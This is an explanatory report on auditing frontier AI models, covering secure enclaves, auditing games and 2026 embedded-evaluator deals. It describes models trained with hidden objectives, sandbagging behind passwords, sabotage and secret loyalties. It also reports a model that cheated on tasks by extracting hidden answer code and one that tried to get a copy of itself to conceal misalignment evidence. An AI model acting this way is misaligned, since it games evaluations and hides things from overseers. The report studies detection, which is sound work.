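*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from a safety benchmark, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content. Google could not see the prompts or answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

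The earlier pilot by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used only GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 trial was an advance because both sides had confidential material at risk.

Each side also had code that it might not want to show the other. The software that OpenMined built for the trial lets a party hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. An auditor could use this to conceal its analysis as well as its prompts.

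Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not fully achieve this design. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that Google could not replace within the project, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

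These gaps matter more because Google was both the developer under test and the cloud provider. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against the customer, and that argument is weaker here. The trial's setup protects well against prompts leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a developer determined to read them.

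The trial also involved no causal interventions, since the evaluators only sent prompts and judged the answers. The model ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to use larger groups of machines. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing costs did.

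### The cost of reading activations in an enclave

Enclaves slow ordinary use of a model only slightly. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5%, and Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. Reading activations slows the model more. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The enclave added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when the vLLM-Lens plugin was reading activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves.

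The difference comes from how the graphics chip receives its instructions. Normally, it replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, and the main processor only has to start the replay. A replay would skip the plugin's code, which has to run between layers, so the plugin turns the recording off. The main processor then sends hundreds of separate instructions per token, and each instruction takes longer because the enclave encrypts this traffic.

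McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings for a model other than GLM-5.1:

| Setting | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no plugin | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no plugin | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with plugin | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages understate the total delay. Reading activations in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as ordinary use outside it. Most of that delay comes from turning the recording off, which makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. The plugin's developers measured a slowdown of only about 20%, perhaps because handling many responses at once makes the delay less noticeable. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the recording on for every layer the auditor is not reading. Even without that improvement, an audit of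 a few hundred prompts would be practical.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment C to the weights w, a short string that fixes them without disclosing them. For a prompt x and an output y, the developer then proves that it knows some w for which

commit(w) = C and f(w, x) = y

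where f is the model's computation. The auditor learns that the committed weights produced the output, and nothing else about them. For a causal intervention, f would include the change to the activations. The proof would then also show that the developer had made the change the auditor asked for, which is difficult to confirm from the output alone.

Unlike attestation, this method requires no trust in a chip maker. If the developer attached such proofs to the product's answers, the auditor could also check that the product used the same weights as the audited model. The proof does not show that the committed weights are safe or that the auditor chose good tests.

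In the auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the auditor's prompts from the developer, who runs the computation and can see the whole audit. An auditor that wants to keep its tests secret would therefore still need an enclave or a trusted third party.

The method is also very slow, because the developer must prove every step of the model's arithmetic as well as compute it. Hazy Research describes existing privacy techniques generally as either harming quality or running several orders of magnitude slower. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the computation, one hour of an agent's work would take about six weeks to prove. Auditors could more realistically request proofs for a few short prompts, chosen at random after the developer has returned all the results. The method is still a research subject for models of this size. It was among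 the topics at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to verify claims about AI systems without open access to their weights.

### Controlled export of results

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, combines several of these protections. The model runs inside confidential computing hardware. The auditor works through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which provides signals for analysis without revealing the raw weights. A controlled export system limits how much information can leave. The proposal includes three setups that differ in whom each side has to trust.

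It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but says that someone still has to build and test the interface. The Gemini trial and the GLM-5.1 test support the claim about hardware for models that fit on one machine, but there is less evidence for models spread over many machines. Pour Demain has proposed a similar design that covers reading activations, steering and gradients, and its GLM-5.1 test suggests that at least reading activations can work at a realistic size.

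An export system would check the type of each result and its size. It might allow text, refusal rates and probe scores, and reject any list as long as an activation vector. It also has to allow for hidden messages, because a malicious program could encode pieces of the weights in the digits of its results. Rounding makes this much harder. Two hundred scores rounded to two decimal places between 0 and 1 can carry at most

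200 × log₂(101) ≈ 1,330 bits

or about 166 bytes. A thief would need some six billion such runs to extract a terabyte. The auditor loses little, since a probe score of 0.83 is as useful as one with ten more digits.

Human reviewers can catch leaks that a fixed rule would miss, such as a paragraph describing the architecture. Organisations that hold confidential health data already check researchers' results before release. But reviewers who work for the developer see the results first and could delay or block unwelcome ones. The developer and auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing on the rules before the first experiment and having software apply them wherever possible. A neutral third party could settle the remaining cases. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such an intermediary, but point out that developers would have to give up some control.

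### Contracts, vetting and separate teams

No technical system can remove what an auditor remembers. Charnock and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. In the US, some senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. If algorithms improve as quickly as the eight-month estimate suggests, a training method would lose much of its value during a wait that long. But long waiting periods make it harder to recruit evaluators, and few people have the necessary skills.

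An evaluation organisation can also separate its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. By the same principle, an organisation that audits two rival developers could assign a different team to each and keep their files apart. The teams could still share general lessons about methods, such as how to build a better control direction. A small organisation may not have enough specialists for two teams, though.

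Logs help a developer notice when an auditor goes beyond the agreed scope, and they provide evidence after a leak. But detailed logs would also let the developer see the auditor's tests. To avoid this, the developer could record only data volumes and types of operation, while a third party holds the full log encrypted and opens it only after an incident.

Hurel and colleagues add that contracts should require evaluators to pass a security assessment before the audit, report breaches, and destroy data when the audit ends. Such terms deter careless and dishonest auditors, but they do little against a foreign intelligence service, and a court cannot undo a leak once a competitor has learned the secret.

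### Whether auditors add much risk

Developers can fairly object that every additional person with access could leak information. The usual reply is that their own employees already have such access. Charnock and colleagues also argue that embedded evaluators, under strict enough terms, could be less likely than employees to carry secrets to a competitor, since employees may be able to move directly to one.

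Adding auditors raises the risk of a leak by a smaller proportion when many employees already have the same access. Suppose 500 employees can run experiments on a model's activations, and ten auditors join them. If each person is equally likely to leak, the total risk rises by 2%. But if only 20 employees can copy the weights, giving ten auditors the same permission would raise the risk of a weight leak by 50%. The comparison with employees is therefore a good argument for letting auditors run interventions on the developer's machines, but not for giving them copies of the weights.

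It is also weaker for remote access. An employee works on a company computer inside the company's network, while a remote auditor brings in a second organisation, which has its own passwords and can make its own mistakes. METR's stolen key and the reported misuse of a contractor's credentials both involved this kind of risk, and on-site work avoids much of it.

Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry about evaluators finding improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims, which may be another reason to refuse access. Secure rooms and export limits cannot remove that risk, and developers should not use them to try, because finding such problems is part of the auditor's job.

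*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. Supervised rooms, isolated machines and a daily export limit need no new research. Together they would let an auditor patch and steer a closed model without taking away its weights or activations.

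## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the auditor missed something. Researchers avoid this problem with auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can measure how often auditors with different access find it.

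### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward model that scored its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing such errors, and later trained it not to reveal the objective. The model developed dozens of odd habits as a result. Anthropic's examples include putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, an auditor had to find the one objective behind all these habits.

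Three of the four teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the motive. They searched the data, used sparse autoencoders, and tried prompts that might expose it. The fourth team had only API access and failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to internals.

| | With training data | Without training data |
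|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three teams, all successful | Not tested |
| API only | Not tested | One team, unsuccessful |

The result therefore can't show which kind of access mattered. The data was probably very important, because it contained the documents that had given the model its motive. According to Anthropic, even the interpretability tools that succeeded in this game worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to that data. The failure of a single team could also reflect its skill or luck.

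Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later removed the training data from the comparison. They had AI agents audit the same model and gave some of them a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text. Agents with the autoencoder found the motive in only 12% to 15% of runs, but those without it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder had not been trained on the planted documents either, so this is the clearest evidence that access to internals helps by itself.

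An earlier agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had chat, training data and interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs, or 42% of the time when Anthropic pooled the findings of many runs. If runs were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, but an auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The two studies don't show that autoencoders can replace training data, because their agents and tools differed too much. But external auditors seldom receive that data, and Anthropic points out that in a real case the harmful examples may be extremely rare or absent.

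### Models that underperform on purpose

Taylor and colleagues compared levels of access within one team. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

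In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes. In the second, it could also fine-tune the models. It had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without training access | Estimate with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
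| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. It would have been right about three if it had called all five honest. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team was partly lucky to be right about Oak, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning benchmark where Oak was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the 90% threshold.

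Yew shows how much expectations can mislead an auditor. It was a copy of a small model that the team knew to be honest, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The team expected more from a larger model, so they treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

Most of the errors in the first phase came from prompting. The team tried many system prompts and looked for unusual improvements, but random prompts improved some honest models more than they improved Cedar. The team had better evidence from its probes, which it had trained on honest and dishonest statements. Cedar's probe scores were clearly high on many tasks, but double negatives also raised the scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes would not have caught Oak, because its probe scores were no higher when it sandbagged than when the password unlocked it.

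Training worked best, but the result depended on the training task. Training on one correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores so broadly that the team changed its mind. The team had no time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, so it used reasoning and coding tasks instead. Oak's scores on the exercises didn't improve, and the team wrongly lowered its estimate.

The second phase also gave the team more time with models it already knew, so training access may not explain the whole change. The rules favoured white-box methods in one respect, because they let the red team optimise its models against black-box monitoring but not train them to defeat white-box detectors. A developer trying to deceive an auditor could train against white-box detectors too.

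### Where prompts and prefilled answers did better

Black-box methods did much better when the hidden flaw was one the model could put into words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold". Another followed an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A small AI auditor then tried to guess the secret, with or without the output of a tool.

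The most effective tools let the auditor write part of the conversation. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. Models that had learned to keep a secret when replying as the assistant often revealed it when writing as the user. With direct prompts for the secret, these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender.

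Tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, also helped, but less. The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if its computation stopped at a middle layer. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is often missing from the activations at that moment. On ordinary prompts that required the model to use the secret, the same tools clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. An auditor who reads activations should therefore choose prompts that require the suspected knowledge, instead of asking about it.

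Nearly every method failed on direct questions about the secret word. Training had suppressed that English word, and prefilling worked better when used to ask for the word in another language.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on more models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty, in separate versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that showed it and on documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

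| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion, in which the model continues raw text with no chat format, did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two kinds of concealment training. Those models had trained on raw text, so continuing it may have drawn out what they had read. None of the white-box tools did as well overall as the three black-box tools with a helper. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3.5 points on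 those with the stronger training.

The models that were hardest to audit were trained on chats and then given the stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, which is less than the sampling error for 224 runs.

These results support black-box methods, but not with the access that ordinary customers have. An auditor needs an interface that accepts raw text, a half-written reply or an unfinished user message. A developer could let an auditor submit all three without exposing activations or weights.

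Sandbagging models may resist these methods because they don't know they are underperforming. Taylor and colleagues found that their sandbaggers did not incriminate themselves more often than honest models when writing the user's messages. They suggest that training a model to imitate a weaker one may teach it to underperform by reflex, without understanding what it is doing. In a practice game, by contrast, the sandbaggers had learned from the outputs of a model told to underperform, and the blue team caught one by reading transcripts in which it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Similarly, AuditBench models trained on descriptions of their behaviour confessed more readily than those trained only on demonstrations of it.

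Prompts can also fail when the behaviour appears only in narrow circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five black-box techniques on models with a planted loyalty. Auditors who did not know whom the model favoured never detected the loyalty, even when they knew the circumstances that activated it. Each combination of model and technique had only 30 completions, so a single result of zero rules out only detection rates above about 10%, but the consistent results across techniques make the overall failure more convincing. The paper tested no methods that use model internals, so it does not show that access to them would have worked.

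### Why a good tool may not help an agent

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping an agent complete the audit. In AuditBench, agents that had text completion without a helper model didn't try it in two thirds of runs. Agents with prefilling often wrote openings that the audited model would probably have produced anyway. The helper model improved results by generating many varied prompts and running them all.

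Tools can also distract an agent. When the agent had 50 transcripts of conversations between the target model and Petri, an automated auditing program, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Agents with the transcripts questioned the target about a third as often, and much of that questioning followed ideas from the transcripts.

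In other cases the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

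Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, which is plausible because Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. But in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, tools for reading activations did not help even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the results did not improve. The tools changed the agent's answers, but their misleading outputs cancelled out the useful ones.

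### Reading compared with intervening

In AuditBench, tools that read activations and tools that change them both had mixed results. The two best white-box tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and steering with a vector derived from prefills that draw out confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which also read activations, were little help. Steering towards honesty was the only one of these tools that did harm for every type of model.

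Which tools help an auditor depends on the behaviour. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each led to 15 successful runs. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. User persona sampling with a helper revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

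Random interventions were weak. Cywiński and colleagues added noise to activations to try to disrupt concealment, but it mostly made the text less coherent. Taylor and colleagues added noise to the weights after their game had ended, then divided each model's best accuracy under noise by its normal accuracy. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where it performed well. That gap would be hard to use on a single model because it is so small.

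All these interventions were meant to make a model reveal something. The auditors in AuditBench had to name a behaviour, and those in Cywiński and colleagues' study had to guess a secret. None of the interventions tested whether a particular representation caused a known behaviour, which is the main purpose of patching or of suppressing evaluation awareness. The results are therefore good evidence about finding hidden flaws but weak evidence about explaining them. Taylor and colleagues suggest ablating or steering the suspicious features they found as a stronger causal test. To test directly whether write access helps auditors explain a behaviour, researchers could show them the behaviour, ask for its cause, and give only some of them write access.

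### False alarms

Auditors must avoid false alarms as well as find planted flaws, because an auditor who flagged every model would miss none of the flawed ones. AuditBench cannot measure false alarms well, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and a wrong guess is not penalised if another of the auditor's ten guesses is right.

In the sandbagging game, the blue team wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging in the first phase. White-box tools can lead to the same error. On the benchmark tasks, the strongest feature in the original Llama 3.3 70B described an assistant explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model was not sandbagging and had not refused anything. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team might have taken such a feature as evidence of sandbagging. Interventions can also mislead auditors. In AuditBench, models steered towards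 honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed up these confessions.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them much easier targets than Cedar. Because the audit included only two harmless models, it rules out only false alarm rates above about 78%.

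### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

How researchers plant a flaw can matter as much as the tool used to find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. For each quirk, they trained several versions of the model with different methods, and adjusted the training so nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often. A tool that detects the quirk itself should do about equally well on all of them.

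Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another altered model's outputs. When that other model had trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure fell to 5.6%. Steering was just as unreliable. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect, and the ranking changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

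Flaws planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easy to find because they put something unusual into the activations. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of the secret-word models, where an auditor can look at which concepts are active just before the reply and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the natural behaviours they studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing stood out. This may explain why the tools that did well in auditing games did not help in their study.

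Researchers can try to hide this signature by mixing in unrelated training data. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed in any for two of their settings, and white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat data. But mixing in data doesn't reliably hide the signature. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data and compared eight pairs of models. The oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

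Planted flaws can also make black-box tools look better than they are. Text completion worked best in AuditBench on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, and a natural flaw may not come from training on such documents. Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch than Cedar's or Oak's, because a model that has to reason about when to underperform might reveal that reasoning in its chain of thought.

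Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four natural cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a Claude model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases are therefore weak evidence that an auditor needs access to internals to think of an explanation. The auditor still has to test the explanation, and unspoken evaluation awareness is hard to test by changing only the prompt.

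Access to an earlier version of the model may help more than a better tool. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing the altered model's activations with those of the original. In the sandbagging game, the rules barred the blue team from identifying the original models. An external auditor could ask the developer for a checkpoint from before a late stage of training, although that checkpoint may already contain a natural flaw.

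Szablewski and colleagues also tested a more realistic way to plant a quirk. They altered some of the data from a model's original training and repeated that stage, instead of adding more training at the end. The resulting models were often among the hardest to audit. The method requires the original training data, so for a closed model only the developer could use it. A developer could build such a model and have external auditors examine it alongside the real one, without telling them which was which.

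## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In an auditing game, the organisers decide what each team may do to the model. An evaluator of a real frontier model has to negotiate this with the developer, and for years the usual result was a short test through an API just before release. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their offices and systems for weeks or months. These embedded evaluators can see checkpoints, training records and internal documents that outsiders rarely saw before. The published terms are much less clear about whether they can also patch, steer or fine-tune the models.

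### Short tests before release

METR has tested models with developers' cooperation since March 2023, when it assessed GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without any company's involvement. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly publish their models' weights, so METR did not need permission. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered areas such as hacking, scheming and planning laboratory work.

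METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an evaluator can learn through an API. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

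| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It thought the wording of the tasks might affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator with API access can test this by changing the wording.

The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was also concerned that if a later model misbehaves less, it may be better aligned or may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot determine which is true, because the evaluator would need deep access to internal systems.

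Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final checkpoint comes too late for some risks. A misaligned model could do serious damage while the developer uses it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that final-checkpoint tests could not have caught a recent incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how well the developer monitors its models, which an evaluator can't learn from the model alone.

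### Access to internal records

Evaluators first got deeper access through documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its report on whether its models might sabotage its work. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a later Anthropic risk report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

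Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's assessment of the risk from misaligned agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and METR also used non-public information. METR reported that, except where noted, redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

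This was a large improvement on testing a finished product. METR could examine models the public had never used and compare what the companies told it with what the models did. But permission to read the raw reasoning doesn't guarantee permission to edit it, and an experiment like Apollo's on o3 requires editing.

According to METR's *Updates*, its staff also spent three weeks at a time testing the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, METR outlined the access that outsiders might need to investigate why an agent had violated human intent.

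The companies kept considerable control over what METR published. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its GPT-5.6 Sol post, under an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

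Anthropic had a similar right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal report and had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced new terms.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to giving this access whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.

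OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by pledging to do the same. The heads of other large developers also called for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

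More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and companies should redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, within a time limit. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings.

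The signatories' fifth condition is that evaluators have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. They make an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

This standard guarantees that evaluators can run causal interventions only if the employees whose access they share can run them. Suppose one team at a company steers models and a separate risk team reads the results. An evaluator with the risk team's access would receive the results but would need the steering team's access to try a different direction or add a control. An agreement should therefore name both the employees whose access the evaluator will share and the permitted operations, such as reading activations, writing to them and fine-tuning.

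### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic has given METR's six-person team company hardware and workspace. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. 春夏冬 and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, both reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six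 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This is the broadest of the announced arrangements and the most likely to include causal interventions. Anthropic has long had internal tools for such interventions and has used steering in its own alignment assessments. If its risk assessment team can use those tools, METR should be able to derive its own direction for "this is a test", suppress it, and add control directions. But "employee-like" describes a general level of access, and many employees of an AI company never work with a model's activations, so the term doesn't establish whether METR can change activations or weights. METR could clarify this by publishing a list of the operations it is allowed to use.

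### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, names the four and sets out protocols for matters such as on-site security, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in a commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI says assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. Its examples are checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff.

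An evaluator with a checkpoint, the source code and unrestricted use of a suitable machine could run any experiment described so far. But "access to a checkpoint" may mean only that the evaluator can send it prompts, so the terms of each pilot are a better guide to what the evaluators can do.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and a focus on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. The team will assess four claims:

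1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer can continue developing frontier models safely only if it can make all four with confidence.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Apollo can speak to researchers and will receive tools and compute for its own tests. Activations, steering and fine-tuning are not on the list, although the unspecified tools might include them. In May, Apollo had asked developers for access to activations and for steered versions of their models.

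Records alone can provide good evidence for the third claim. If Apollo read a random sample of 100,000 internal sessions and found no attempt at subversion, it could rule out a rate above about 0.003%, assuming it would recognise every attempt. At that rate, ten million sessions could still contain up to 300 attempts.

The second claim is harder to assess without interventions, because a model may behave well only when it recognises an evaluation. Apollo could repeat its o3 experiment if OpenAI let it edit the chain of thought. If the model never mentions the test, Apollo would need to suppress the model's recognition of it in the activations. Assessing the fourth claim also requires some intervention, because a monitor can miss subversion if the written reasoning omits what led to it.

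For the first claim, checkpoints and records of training interventions are useful together. If OpenAI changed a reward halfway through training, Apollo can compare the model before and after, but the rest of training also continued during that period, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the change. A controlled experiment would train two copies from the earlier checkpoint, one with the new reward and one without it. This requires permission to train the model and a lot of compute.

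Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that suppressing evaluation awareness doubled a model's rate of covert actions. If OpenAI declined to attest to that, Apollo could publish the finding only after repeating the experiment, which would require permission to steer the model. Without that permission, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

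#### METR

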